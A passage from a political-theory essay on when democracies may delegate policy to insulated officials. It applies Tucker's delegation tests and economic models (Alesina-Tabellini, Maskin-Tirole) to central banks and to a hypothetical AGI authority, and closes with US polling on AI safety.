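The inflation target passes most clearly when elected politicians set it and the central bank chooses only the interest rate, an arrangement economists call instrument independence. A bank that also sets the target has goal independence, and so decides part of what society should want. Majone (2006), in *Is the European Constitutional Settlement Really Successful and Stable?*, reports that the European Central Bank has both kinds. He defends this as a second-best arrangement, since the EU has no economic government to act as a counterweight. Even with instrument independence, a bank's decisions affect savers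 and borrowers differently, so the target passes test 5 only if those effects stay limited.

Income tax rates fail Tucker's test for delegation, even though the tools work and politicians have a commitment problem. Better experts or a better-designed board would not help. Legislators can remedy some legitimacy problems, such as a vague goal, by writing a clearer one. But if a body's task is to decide who should pay, they have to take the decision back. Tucker also recognises that society loses something when politicians keep a task that an insulated body could legitimately do better.

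### Few policies are purely efficient

Follesdal and Hix accept that democracies may insulate a policy from voters if it reliably harms no one. But they doubt that there are many such policies, especially ones with only one right answer. In the example of the northerners and southerners, policies A and B both benefit everyone, but the choice between them decides which group gains more. An official who looks only for Pareto improvements has no reason to choose one over the other.

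They argue that real policies lie on a continuum from efficient to redistributive. Safety standards for consumer products and court rulings on property rights are at the efficient end, because few answers are correct once the law is clear. Interest rates and competition policy come next, followed by most of the EU's market rules. Opening national markets, for example, makes the whole economy more efficient but hurts firms that had produced only for customers at home. Limits on factory emissions correct a market failure, but producers tend to lose from them. EU spending is at the redistributive end, since farmers, poor regions and research scientists receive large sums while taxpayers and consumers bear the cost.

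They conclude that Majone's theory gives no reason to insulate policies from voters when those policies allow choices about distribution. Either he is wrong about what the EU does, or the EU would have to hand many of its powers back to the member states.

In 1998 Majone reserved for majorities the questions on which redistributive concerns prevail. This standard allows for differences of degree, so he does not need to claim that delegated policies have no effect on distribution. He is willing to go some way toward handing back powers, and suggests that the EU could gain legitimacy more easily by limiting its activities and answering for its results than by encouraging people to participate through the European Parliament. Turnout in European elections fell from 63% in 1979 to 45.7% in 2004, even as the Parliament gained power. He also does not expect more debate to resolve redistributive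 conflicts, and cites the endless arguments over farm policy. In *Transaction-cost efficiency and the democratic deficit* (2010), he complains that critics try to fix the EU's democratic deficit by copying national practices instead of looking for its causes in the process of integration.

The turnout figures suggest that a stronger parliament did not win voters over, though turnout can fall for many reasons. They do not show that people who lost from EU policies had good reason to accept them. National democracy may be hard to copy in the EU, but a country that already has a working parliament can use it to decide who should gain and lose before delegating the rest. Majone's advice to narrow the task is more useful there, because the legislature can deal with policies in the middle of the continuum by making the large distributive choices itself and leaving the smaller ones to an insulated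 body.

Follesdal and Hix also raise a problem for the test of settled purpose, which is that citizens form their preferences partly by hearing rival parties argue. If no party contests a policy, voters may seem to agree only because they have never heard an alternative, and they will struggle to judge whether officials could have done better. Follesdal and Hix add that independent regulators are lobbied heavily by the firms they oversee, so a regulator insulated from voters may still neglect the public's interests. Tucker's demand for wide public debate before delegation partly answers the first problem. But people may change their minds after the law has passed, so the legislature has reason to review the body's purpose from time to time, as well as its performance.

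Tucker's conditions also leave open how large a choice must be to count as "big". He does not think a theorist can settle this, because politics and administration do not divide neatly, and in his words, "What counts as politics can be determined only through politics itself." Elected legislators therefore have to decide in public which choices are small enough to delegate. If an insulated body decided this, it would be setting the limits of its own power.

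## What do economic models say about giving a task to an official rather than a politician?

Tucker's conditions rule out some tasks for insulated bodies, but a legislature also needs to know whether officials would do the remaining tasks better than politicians. Alesina and Tabellini modelled this question in *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007). They assume that officials are no more capable or public-spirited than politicians and differ only in who judges them. Voters judge a politician at the next election. An official such as a central bank governor wants other professionals and possible employers to think they are capable, whether to get a better job later or out of pride.

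### Talent, effort and luck

Society first decides who will control a policy. That person then chooses how hard to work, without yet knowing how good they will be at the task. The result is

y = θ + a + ε

where θ is talent, a is effort and ε is luck. Talent has a standard deviation of T around its average, and luck has a standard deviation of L around zero. Everyone can see the result, but nobody can tell how much of it came from talent, effort or luck. Effort has a cost, C(a), which rises more and more steeply. Alesina and Tabellini rule out contracts that pay for results, because public policy has many goals that are hard to measure. With such contracts the official would always be the better choice.

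The official and the politician maximise different things:

- Official: the talent that observers expect the official to have after seeing y, minus C(a)
- Politician: the probability that y ≥ W, minus C(a)

W is the bar for re-election, which equals the result that voters would expect from an average replacement.

Observers know roughly how hard an official will work, so they attribute a fraction T²/(T² + L²) of any result above what they expected to talent. An extra unit of effort raises their estimate of the official's talent by that fraction, and the official works until the burden of another unit would outweigh the benefit of a higher estimate. Observers expect this effort, so it doesn't lead them to overestimate the official's talent, but an official who worked less would seem less talented.

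For a politician, extra effort pays only if it lifts a result from just below the bar to just above it. The gain from another unit of effort is about 0.4/√(T² + L²), which is the height of the bell curve of possible results at the bar. If the cost of effort is a²/2, each person's effort equals the gain from another unit. With L = 1, they work this hard:

| Spread of talent (T) | Official's effort | Politician's effort |
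|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.18 |

Almost anyone can do a simple task, so ability varies little and the politician works harder than the official. Ability varies widely in difficult technical tasks, so a good result is stronger evidence of talent. This gives the official more reason to work hard to prove themselves, while the politician's chances of re-election depend more on talent, which effort cannot change. In this model, officials therefore do better at technical tasks.

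Both put in less effort when results depend more on luck, and Alesina and Tabellini conclude that poor monitoring is not a reason to prefer either. However, their formulas imply that the official's effort falls faster as luck increases. With T = 1, the official works harder when L = 1, but the politician works harder when L = 3 (0.13 against 0.10). This matters for a body meant to prevent rare disasters, because its record depends heavily on luck. Professional peers can reduce the problem if they can judge the official's work better than voters can.

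### Dividing the gains

Majone would keep all redistribution away from unelected officials. Alesina and Tabellini's result is less simple. Suppose a policy produces a benefit for three identical voters, and whoever controls the policy also divides the benefit. The official works as hard as before, because observers judge the official's talent by the size of the total benefit. The politician needs only two votes and so gives two voters half each and the third nothing.

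Those two voters expect the politician to go on favouring them. They don't know whom a challenger would favour, so they expect only a third of the cake on average from one. They will therefore re-elect a politician who produces a smaller cake. If average talent is 3, T = 1 and luck plays no part, the politician's effort falls from 0.40 to 0.22 and the chance of re-election rises from 50% to 86%.

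Alesina and Tabellini judge who should have the task by asking what voters would choose behind a veil of ignorance, before they know whether they will be in the majority. Voters who don't mind risk care only about the size of the total to be divided, and for them the official is the better choice in more cases than when there is nothing to divide. For voters who do mind risk, it matters whether they can instruct the official to be fair. Suppose three people share a total of 6. A fair official gives each person 2, a politician gives 3 to each member of a majority of two, and an official without instructions might give all 6 to one person. If the total is the same in each case, risk-averse voters would prefer the fair official to the politician, and the politician to the official without instructions.

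Alesina and Tabellini changed their verdict on redistribution as they revised their work. The first draft, *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2003), listed purely redistributive policies among those better left to politicians. Their 2004 version distinguished fair officials from unfair ones but considered unfair ones more plausible, because precise instructions for redistribution are hard to write in a complex world. In the published paper, they call the answer ambiguous and say that voters behind the veil of ignorance would generally prefer an official who can be told to be fair.

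It also adds evidence from India, where an independent Finance Commission distributes revenue among the states by criteria set in advance, such as poverty. A second body, the Planning Commission, included politicians and also transferred money to the states. Stuti Khemani compared the two and found that the independent commission's transfers were more consistent with the stated aim of equity. This is only one case, but it counts against the view that unelected officials can never be trusted to redistribute money.

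These two cases are less of a problem for Majone than they may seem, because in both someone else had already decided what counted as fair. The fair official follows an instruction that everyone would have accepted beforehand, and the Finance Commission had its criteria before it distributed any money. Deciding what is fair is easy when three identical voters share a cake, because equal shares are the obvious answer. If one voter is poorer and another did more to produce the cake, they will disagree about what to tell the official, and the model includes no rule for how they should settle it.

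In *Why Do Politicians Delegate?* (2005), Alesina and Tabellini argue that politicians prefer to keep control of redistribution, whatever voters want, because it helps them build a winning coalition and lets them get away with less effort. They also argue that politicians like to hand over risky policies so that someone else takes the blame. Unelected tax boards could therefore be rare even if voters would be better off with them, and politicians may be eager to delegate a dangerous decision even when they shouldn't.

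### Changing goals, losers and lobbies

A second paper, *Bureaucrats or politicians?* Part II (2008), considers policies that involve several tasks, as most do. It finds that politicians are preferable when society's preferences are uncertain, when losers need compensation, or when policies affect one another. Officials are preferable when politicians would be tempted to break promises or favour the short term, and when vested interests have a lot at stake. The 2004 version shows how several of these results arise.

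Suppose voters may later want either of two things but must write the official's mandate now. They name the more likely one, and the official works only on that, because success at anything else would earn no credit. A politician waits to see what voters want. If luck plays no part and T = 0.5, the official's effort is 1 and the politician's is 0.80, so the official is the better choice only if the mandate has more than an 80% chance of naming what voters will want. Cautious voters would require a higher chance. This helps to explain why politicians run foreign policy, even though it is difficult and people surely differ in their ability at it. Americans' foreign policy preferences changed substantially after September 11, 2001, and no mandate written in 2000 could have anticipated how. Instrument independence reduces this problem if politicians revise the goal when preferences change.

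Politicians are better suited than officials to tasks where the losers should be compensated, because politicians need the losers' votes. If a new highway would benefit most people but harm the owners of the land, a politician can combine the highway with payments to the owners. An official with a mandate to build the best highway might build a better one, but would have no reason to compensate them.

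Vested interests can bribe both politicians and officials, but campaign contributions, which are legal, are useful only to politicians. An official is therefore harder to capture where courts punish bribery, though this advantage largely disappears where courts are weak. Alesina and Tabellini concede in a footnote that firms may also win over officials with the prospect of well-paid jobs after they leave office. This is a serious problem for their model, in which officials work hard because they hope for a better job. If AI companies offer the best jobs to AI experts, a safety official who wants to impress future employers may have conflicting reasons to do the job well and to go easy on those companies.

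The risk of short-termism is a reason to give a task to officials, because they often serve for longer than an electoral cycle and their reputations may suffer later for a short-sighted policy. Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate found that electricity was cheaper in American states that elected their utility regulators. Alesina and Tabellini suggest that elected regulators may have reduced investment by keeping prices low. But it could also be that appointed regulators allowed higher prices because they were too friendly to the utilities, and we cannot tell from prices alone which explanation is right.

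An official can also help without making the decision. In the 2004 version, politicians have a reason to think further ahead if a watchdog knows what the government is doing and tells voters. The European Commission did something like this when it drew attention to excessive budget deficits, even where governments escaped the fines.

### When politicians pander

Politicians may work hard and still choose the wrong policy because voters want it. *The Politician and the Judge* (Maskin and Tirole, 2004) studies this danger in a model with two decisions, one before an election and one after. Each is a choice between two options. The public thinks one option is probably right, and is correct with probability p. The officeholder knows which option is right but may not want it, and shares the public's interests with probability s. Maskin and Tirole call an official who never faces re-election a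 "judge", but they mean the analysis to cover appointed bureaucrats too.

If voters decide both questions themselves, they can expect to get 2p of them right. A judge always chooses the option he or she prefers, so the expected number is 2s. A politician who badly wants to stay in office will choose the popular option before the election and the preferred one after it, which gives p + s. A politician who cares more about the decision than about keeping the job doesn't pander, and voters can then use the first decision to judge whose interests the politician shares. If s = 0.7, the expected number of right decisions is:

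| Who decides | Public is right 60% of the time | Public is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Voters, by referendum | 1.20 | 1.60 |
| A judge | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| A politician who panders | 1.30 | 1.50 |
| A politician who does not pander | 1.44 | 1.53 |

A politician who panders achieves p + s, which is halfway between what voters and a judge would achieve, and so is never the best choice. The case for a judge is stronger on technical questions, because the public is more likely to be wrong about them and a politician who intends to do the popular thing has little reason to spend time and money finding out what is right.

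These figures assume that voters don't learn whether the first decision was right until after the election. If they are likely enough to find out in time, even a politician with other interests will make the right decision to be re-elected. The expected number of right decisions is then 1 + s, or 1.70, which is higher than any in the table. When staying in office is worth twice as much to politicians as getting their way now, a better than even chance of voters finding out is enough. Judges are therefore most useful when voters are slow to learn whether a decision was right.

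Maskin and Tirole would leave the most important decisions, such as whether to go to war, to elected politicians or even to a referendum. They reason that a politician who expects to be remembered for a decision is less likely to pander. Even if the politician decided no better than a judge, voters could use the decision to identify and remove someone who did not share their interests. They also think judges should have narrower discretion than politicians, because the public cannot use what it learns from a judge's choices to replace the judge.

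When a majority and a minority want different things, an unelected judge is the better choice if the majority is likely to seriously harm the minority, while an elected politician is best if that danger is moderate. Maskin and Tirole see the American Constitution as a way of switching between the two, since cases involving a constitutional right go to the judges.

### How the criteria apply to AGI

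Neither pair of economists wrote about AI, so applying their criteria to AGI takes some judgment. In this table, "official" means a criterion favours giving the task to someone voters cannot remove, and a dash means the criterion matters little.

| Criterion | Test a model | Permit training | Permit deployment | Allocate access | Share with other states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical ability varies widely | Official | Official | Official | Mixed | Mixed |
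| Voters know little about the question | Official | Official | Official | Politician | Mixed |
| Voters learn late whether the decision was right | Mixed | Official | Mixed | Politician | Official |
| Short-term gains are tempting | Official | Official | Official | Mixed | Official |
| Vested interests have large stakes | Official | Official | Official | Official | Official |
| Public preferences may change | – | Politician | Politician | Politician | Politician |
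| Losers need compensation | – | Mixed | Politician | Politician | Politician |
| Other policies are closely involved | – | Politician | Politician | Politician | Politician |
| The decision is exceptionally important | – | Politician | Politician | Mixed | Politician |

Testing is the only decision for which no criterion favours a politician. For the other decisions the criteria conflict, sometimes for related reasons. Deployment could make AI companies a lot of money, which is a reason to keep the decision away from politicians who need campaign contributions. It could also put many people out of work, which is a reason to give the decision to a politician, because an official with a safety mandate could not compensate them.

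Maskin and Tirole's model supports conflicting conclusions about who should decide whether to permit a training run. If an authority refuses, voters may never learn whether the system would have been dangerous, which favours a judge. But permitting the wrong run could be as momentous as going to war, which favours a politician. Decisions about who gets access to a model score differently from the rest because people can more easily tell when they have been refused, and because deciding who should come first depends less on technical knowledge.

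The criteria are not equally important and the models give no common scale for weighing them, so adding up the entries in each column would not settle who should do a task. Some conflicts between criteria become less severe if politicians and officials divide the work. Maskin and Tirole note that independent evaluators such as the US General Accounting Office can tell voters more about how elected officials have performed, and suggest that an elected evaluator might pander as well. If independent testers reported the dangers of an AI model before an election, a minister who had ignored those dangers would have more to fear from voters.

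### What a welfare score leaves out

Maskin and Tirole's basic model assumes that every question has a right answer, which all voters would accept if fully informed. This is plausible for whether an AI model can help someone make a pathogen, but much less plausible for how many expected deaths a medical advance is worth, because well-informed people may still disagree about that. If they do, it isn't clear what it would mean for an official to be right 70% of the time.

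In the model, a politician's efforts to find out what the public thinks also count as waste. Maskin and Tirole acknowledge that this may exaggerate the case against elected government, because they assume that public opinion doesn't help to find the right decision. When the decision is about which risks people are willing to live with, a good decision has to take their opinions into account.

In both models, an arrangement is judged by how well off it leaves voters, and a vote has value only if it makes politicians work harder, choose better or lose their jobs when they should. A judge who is right 70% of the time scores the same whether appointed by an elected legislature or installed by seizing power. Citizens have good reason to care about the difference, and someone who loses a job or is refused access to an AI model may reasonably object to having had no say, even if the decision was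 correct. The economic models can give a legislature evidence that delegation would produce better results, but the legislature would still have to justify taking the decision away from voters.

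## Do central banks themselves stay on the right side of the line?

An inflation target passed the six delegation tests on the assumption that a central bank's effects on savers and borrowers stay limited. Some critics think that assumption was false even before the financial crisis of 2007–08, and others think it became false when central banks responded to the crisis by buying assets on a huge scale. If either group is right, central banks, the theory's best example, break its rule against big distributive choices.

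### How monetary policy moves money between people

Suppose a central bank cuts its interest rate and all other rates fall from 4% to 3%. A family with a variable-rate mortgage of $200,000 pays $2,000 less interest a year, while a pensioner with $50,000 in the bank receives $500 less. A bond that pays $100 a year forever rises in price from $2,500 to about $3,333, because it now takes that much money to earn $100 a year. Its owner can sell at a profit, but someone still saving for retirement has to pay a third more for the same income. Cheaper credit also encourages firms to hire, which helps people who would otherwise be out of work.

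If prices then rise faster than people expected, borrowers gain again. An unexpected 6% rise in prices reduces the real value of a fixed $200,000 debt by about $11,300, and the lender loses as much. Tucker counts the ability to impose this "inflation tax" among the latent fiscal powers of central banks.

When short-term interest rates are already near zero, a central bank can create money and buy bonds with it, which is known as quantitative easing (QE). This lowers long-term rates and raises the prices of bonds and other assets. The political philosopher Jens van ’t Klooster writes in *The Ethics of Delegating Monetary Policy* that the European Central Bank (ECB) had spent €2.6 trillion this way by December 2018. He notes that people object to QE partly because the richest 5% of households own so much of these assets.

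### Who gains, according to the data

Economists disagree about whether lower interest rates increase or reduce inequality. In a 2017 paper, Olivier Coibion and three colleagues used survey data on American households since 1980 and found that inequality in earnings, income and spending rose after the Federal Reserve unexpectedly tightened policy. This suggests that low rates help poorer people.

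Asger Lau Andersen and his co-authors reached the opposite conclusion for Denmark in 2023. Denmark pegs its currency to the euro, and previously pegged it to the German mark, so its central bank has to follow foreign interest rates whatever the state of the Danish economy. This helped them separate the effects of a rate change from those of the conditions that usually prompt one. Using official records on all Danish households from 1987 to 2014, they estimated that a one-percentage-point rate cut raised disposable income over two years by less than 0.5% at the bottom of the income distribution, by about 1.5% in the middle and by about 5% for the top 1%.

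The data may explain part of the disagreement. Household surveys like the American one cover the very rich poorly, but the Danish records include them, along with the shares, houses and debts through which they gain most.

The answer also depends on how one measures inequality. In 2018 Philip Bunn, Alice Pugh and Chris Yeates of the Bank of England compared British households' finances after the monetary easing of 2008–14 with an estimate of what they would have been without it. The usual measures of inequality barely changed, because rich and poor gained by similar percentages. But in pounds, the least wealthy tenth of households gained about £3,000 each and the wealthiest tenth about £350,000. Two households that started with £15,000 and £1.75 million would gain these amounts if their wealth rose by 20%.

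These comparisons are with a world in which the central bank did less, and other people would have lost in that world. A bank that refuses to ease in a recession protects the income of savers at the expense of people who lose their jobs. No interest rate is neutral, so a central bank cannot obey Tucker's rule by doing nothing.

### A rule that would abolish independence

The philosopher Peter Dietsch (2019), in *Independent Agencies, Distribution, and Legitimacy*, argues that Tucker's ban on independent agencies making choices about distributional trade-offs is unrealistic. Monetary policy now has significant distributive consequences, so the ban would require governments to end the independence of central banks. Dietsch thinks this would be just as undesirable as leaving those consequences unchecked, because independence makes a central bank's promises credible. He would keep independence,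 constrain the banks' discretion, and look for institutional arrangements that manage the tension between distribution and legitimacy.

He infers that central banks make big choices from the consequences of their policies. But Tucker bans only the choices, and a central bank could in principle have large effects on distribution without ever choosing between groups.

In practice central banks do decide how many jobs to give up for stable prices. After Britain voted to leave the EU in 2016, the pound fell and the Bank of England expected inflation to exceed its target. It tolerated the inflation rather than raise interest rates, arguing that raising them would have put another 250,000 people out of work. The German Bundesbank had faced a similar choice after reunification and refused to let inflation rise, which van ’t Klooster says caused a deep recession.

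Shireen Morris argues in *Against Increased Central Bank Independence in Australia* that interest-rate decisions in general involve a big distributional trade-off, because central banks sacrifice employment to achieve price stability. If she is right, returning to the simpler methods used before 2008 would not solve the problem.

### Van ’t Klooster's alternative

Van ’t Klooster agrees that central bankers make political choices, by which he means moral choices on important and contested public issues. Their mandates often make this unavoidable. American law, for example, requires the Fed to promote maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates, but doesn't specify what to do when these goals conflict.

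He nevertheless rejects the principle that elected governments must always be able to reverse the decisions of unelected experts, a view he traces to the economist Paul Samuelson's 1964 testimony to Congress. Applied consistently, the principle would also rule out independent competition authorities and financial supervisors. His main objection is that it restricts democracy. Whether to have an independent central bank is a contested political question, and Samuelson's principle would stop voters from electing a government to create one.

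Van 't Klooster argues that a government may delegate political choices if it can show that the gain in the quality of policy is worth the loss of economic sovereignty. Economic sovereignty is the power of elected governments to achieve their economic aims, and a government loses little of it if the central bank mostly does what ministers would have done anyway. The quality of policy includes openness and accountability as well as good results.

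Before 2008, supporters of central bank independence could argue that the loss of democratic control was small. Short-term interest rates were too blunt a tool to favour particular groups reliably, and few people disputed the goal of stable prices. Since then, central banks have acquired tools that can target individual states, firms and even citizens. When the ECB bought corporate bonds, its national branches concentrated on oil and gas companies in Spain and Italy and on carmakers in Germany. The purchases included bonds from the airline Ryanair and the luxury group LVMH but none from sustainable energy companies. A government that wanted to make green investment cheaper would have bought different bonds.

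He also doubts that central bankers are especially good at these newer tasks. In data on 20 central banks from 1950 to 2000, 47% of board members had never worked outside finance or bureaucracy, and those from finance preferred higher interest rates than those from government. Central bankers who care about inequality have to frame their arguments in terms of price stability, because their mandate allows no other reason.

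He suggests three kinds of reform and expects governments will need all of them. Legislatures could write mandates that specify how to weigh one goal against another. Governments could have more say over which instruments central banks use. Central banks could recruit people with wider expertise and change the career incentives of their officials.

Van ’t Klooster was writing when inflation was too low. The economist Larry Summers had argued in 2017 that this weakened the case for independence, since the commitment problem assumes that politicians want too much inflation. Tucker replied that politicians would have struggled to provide enough stimulus after 2008, because low rates are unpopular with savers, who tend to vote, and because investors would not have trusted politicians to refrain from inflating away the public debt. American inflation then rose above 8% in 2022, which made the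 original argument for independence relevant again. But central banks still had their targeted tools when inflation returned, so the part of van ’t Klooster's case that concerns those tools still stands.

A weakness of his framework is that he judges delegation by the aims of the government that delegates. Suppose a government that favours property owners gives an insulated board power over credit and fills it with people who share that preference. The board could serve that government's aims well even after voters had replaced the government. Tucker's ban protects the people who would lose from such an arrangement, which is a reason to repair the ban rather than discard it.

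### Side effects and choosing winners

Defenders of independence can distinguish between helping a group as a side effect and choosing to help it. A bank that cuts rates because inflation is below target makes homeowners richer, but it would have made the same cut if everyone rented. It would be choosing whom to help if it cut rates in order to make homeowners richer. Defenders can add that elected governments remain free to tax the winners and compensate the losers, so politicians still decide how to share the results of the bank's policy.

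Tucker's rules for asset purchases support this division of work. A central bank should buy no more than it needs to. If it may buy private assets, it should buy across as many sectors as possible, choose individual assets by a formula as far as it can, and publish how it values them. A formula still has distributive effects. For example, buying bonds in proportion to the existing market favours companies large enough to issue them. But legislators can debate and approve a formula beforehand, which they cannot do with a list that officials draw up as they go along.

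Officials cannot excuse every effect they foresee by calling it a side effect. If two tools would achieve the inflation target equally well and one does much more for shareholders, choosing that one is a distributive decision, even though the target is not. The Bank of England did not want to make anyone unemployed in 2016, but a loss of 250,000 jobs would have been too large to dismiss just because it was unintended.

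Taxes are also a less reliable remedy than the defenders suggest. A 20% tax on a household's gain of £350,000 would leave it with £280,000, and governments usually collect such taxes only when the owner sells. A higher tax could take more, but the government would first have to know how much of the gain came from monetary policy. Economists do not agree even on which groups gain most, and some effects take years to appear. In the euro area there is an additional problem, because one central bank's policy affects people in many countries, and each national parliament sets its own taxes.

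Money cannot undo some losses. Unemployment benefits replace part of a worker's income but not the years of experience the worker would have gained, and lower interest rates do not reopen a bankrupt factory. The Australian government can legally override its central bank, a power that survived a recent attempt to repeal it. An override can change the bank's next decision but cannot restore jobs already lost.

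Elected governments can do irreversible damage too. Van ’t Klooster cites research that Margaret Thatcher's monetary policy, which she pursued despite the Bank of England's opposition, destroyed 15% of British industry and put 1.5 million people out of work, and that this was largely avoidable. Giving such decisions to politicians lets the people harmed vote against those responsible, though it does not make the decisions better. British voters had that chance in 1983 and re-elected Thatcher.

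### Why Downey wants repeated decisions

A legislature's power to correct a central bank does little if legislators never consider using it. Leah Downey, a political economist at King's College London, argues in her book *Our Money* that this has happened in the United States. According to *Banking on Democracy*, Chris Hughes's critical review of the book, she accepts that the Fed may be legally legitimate but thinks democracy requires Congress to keep shaping monetary policy. She wants an "iterative" process in which legislators revisit how policy should work, for instance by repeatedly renewing the Fed's charter.

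When legislators delegate a power and don't revisit the law, officials have to adapt it to new circumstances. INET's *The Origins of the Modern Era of the Federal Reserve* relays Downey's account of how the Fed under Ben Bernanke used elastic language to rewrite the mandate Congress had given it. In 2019 Fed officials toured the country to hear the public's views on their strategy, but they decided what to change themselves.

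A scheduled renewal vote also requires supporters of a Fed power to win a new majority in Congress, or the power expires. Without that vote, the power can survive even if most members would no longer grant it, because American laws are hard to pass and hard to repeal.

Downey does not want to give this control to the president. In the Rhodes Center interview *Independent from who exactly?* (2025), she rejects both central bank independence as it now exists and President Trump's attempts to control the Fed through its board. If Trump's aim were democracy, she says, he would ask Congress to revise the Federal Reserve Act. The US Constitution gives Congress power over money, and she thinks concentrating that power in one elected person contradicts centuries of democratic thought.

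Hughes replies that Congress is much less passive than Downey claims. Since 1980 it has made many changes, including to the Fed's supervision of banks, its methods of carrying out monetary policy and its authority to monitor risks to the financial system. He also thinks constant intervention would take up time and make policy less effective. Some of Downey's suggestions make this worry more serious. She proposes that Congress might have the Fed reduce the cost of projects that legislators favour, such as green technology, a military campaign or a wall on the border. Legislators who could do this whenever they liked would find it hard to convince anyone that they would put low inflation first.

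Her argument for scheduled decisions doesn't depend on those suggestions. Congress could vote every five years on the Fed's objectives and on which assets it may buy, and leave interest rates to the Fed in between. Most wage agreements would end before the next vote, so workers and firms could rely on the current mandate. Someone lending for 30 years would have to guess the outcome of at least five votes and might demand a higher interest rate. Congress could reduce this cost by reviewing the inflation goal less often than the newer tools, and by letting only contested powers, such as buying company bonds, expire if it failed to agree.

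Supporters of independence have also proposed narrowing central banks' powers. Heynen (2026) wants Congress to entrench the Fed's independence more clearly in law and restrict its discretion in contested areas outside monetary policy and bank regulation. In *Central Bank Independence*, the economist John Cochrane (2025) argues that the Fed needs stronger limits on its mandate and tools, and that independence alone will not provide the commitment it is supposed to.

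### Three questions about any distributive effect

Tucker's ban becomes more workable if it applies differently to different effects. Legislators can ask three questions about each one:

- Is it chosen or incidental? An effect is incidental if officials would have acted in the same way without it and had no equally good tool that avoided it.
- How large is it? Averages can hide heavy losses for a few people, and percentages can hide large differences in cash.
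- Can elected bodies reverse it? They need to learn of the effect in time, have the legal power and the votes to act, and be able to restore or replace what people have lost.

An insulated body may cause an incidental effect if the effect is small or if elected bodies can realistically reverse it. Otherwise, elected politicians have to authorise the effect beforehand. They should also make any significant choice of winners and losers themselves, even if they could later undo it, because the losers are entitled to a vote on it.

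| Central bank action | Chosen or incidental? | How large? | Reversible? | Who should decide? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small rate change in normal times | Incidental | Small for most people | Mostly, through taxes and benefits | The bank |
| Sharp rate rise to end high inflation | Incidental, but officials choose how many jobs to risk | Large | Often not, for lost jobs and firms | The bank, within a trade-off that politicians have approved |
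| Broad purchases of government bonds | Incidental if no equally good tool is available | Large in cash for the wealthy | Partly, through taxes | The bank, under limits that the legislature reviews |
| Purchases of selected companies' bonds | Chosen, unless a formula in law selects them | Large for the companies | Only partly | The legislature, at least for the formula |

To approve a trade-off beforehand, politicians would have to tell the bank not only to keep prices stable but also how quickly to bring inflation back to target after a shock and how much unemployment it may accept in doing so. The British government already states every year what it means by price stability, but most central banks interpret their mandates themselves. US law leaves the Fed to decide how to weigh jobs against prices, so by this standard even its ordinary interest-rate policy can cross the line when the stakes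 are high.

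## Do citizens agree enough about AGI for its purpose to be delegated?

The first delegation test requires citizens to agree, across parties and over time, on what the task is for. Few people dispute a central bank's goal of stable prices, and an AGI authority would need a goal with similar support. American polls show broad agreement on some aims for AI and much less on others.

### What counts as settled

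People can agree on a purpose and still disagree about how to achieve it. Two voters who both want stable prices may disagree about whether the last interest rate rise was wise, and they can leave that question to the central bank. But if only one of them would accept 6% inflation to save jobs, they disagree about how price stability ranks against other goals, and an official told only to keep prices stable has to side with one of them. Similarly, two people may both want AI to be safe, but only one of them would accept a ten-year delay in curing cancer to make it safer.

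The agreement also has to last, because members of an insulated body stay in office after the politicians who appointed them leave. No particular percentage makes a purpose settled, but a 70% majority drawn from both parties is better evidence that it is settled than one drawn mostly from a single party, because it is more likely to survive a change of government.

### Safety before speed

About two in three Americans think AI is developing too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% of adults held this view in February, while 19% said the pace was about right and 2% said it was too slow. Shortly before the midterm elections, Associated Press' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reported 64%, 27% and 8% for the same three answers, from a poll with the research centre NORC.

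Most Americans also say they would accept slower progress in return for safety. In a nationally representative Gallup survey from 2025, 80% said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, while 9% preferred developing AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer rules (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). Keeping the rules was the choice of 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans. Respondents weren't asked which rules they had in mind. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports a similar result from a May survey of 1,002 registered voters, in which 80% would put protecting the public interest first and 19% would put promoting innovation first.

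The most detailed questions come from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters. Mandatory safety testing before release had 71% support and 13% opposition, with 72% of both Democrats and Republicans in favour. Eighty-two percent agreed that companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it, and 8% disagreed. These numbers may be somewhat too high. The institute recruited people through opt-in web panels, which are less reliable than random samples, and questions that ask people to agree or disagree tend to attract agreement.

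Even with a generous allowance for such errors, large majorities in both parties want AI kept under human control and tested before release. The wish to avoid catastrophe is no more obvious than the wish for stable prices, a goal that many democracies delegate to independent central banks.

### Should anyone build AGI?

Agreement is weaker on whether AGI should exist at all. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 adults and described "expert-level AI" to them as autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, which is close to AGI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reports the results in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). Of those surveyed, 17% thought nobody should ever develop expert-level AI, 40% wanted development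 to stop until the technology was proven safe and controllable, and 5% wanted it developed as quickly as possible. For superhuman AI, 64% chose one of the first two answers, including 30% who thought nobody should ever develop it.

Together, the 17% and the 40% form a majority against the current course, as the institute says, but the two groups want different things from an AGI authority. The 17% would want it to refuse every application, however good the evidence of safety, while the 40% would want it to approve a system shown to be safe.

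Opinion on a pause depends heavily on the alternative. In the same survey, 64% supported an immediate pause until advanced AI was proven safe, but 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development, so many people must have supported both. When the AI Policy Institute made people choose, they preferred a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, lasting until research proved them safe, to no regulation by 63% to 17%. But they preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. Campaigners for a pause and their opponents can therefore each truthfully cite a result that favors their side. A legislature choosing among all three options should give more weight to the comparison with safety standards, because it shows how people rank a ban against its closest competitor.

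### How much safety, at what price?

People who want AI "proven safe" may also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Someone who would accept a one-in-a-million chance of disaster and someone who would accept one in a hundred can both say they want proof of safety first. The public also sees large benefits in the technology. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 83% thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI, while 64% thought the risk of systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways was a good reason not to.

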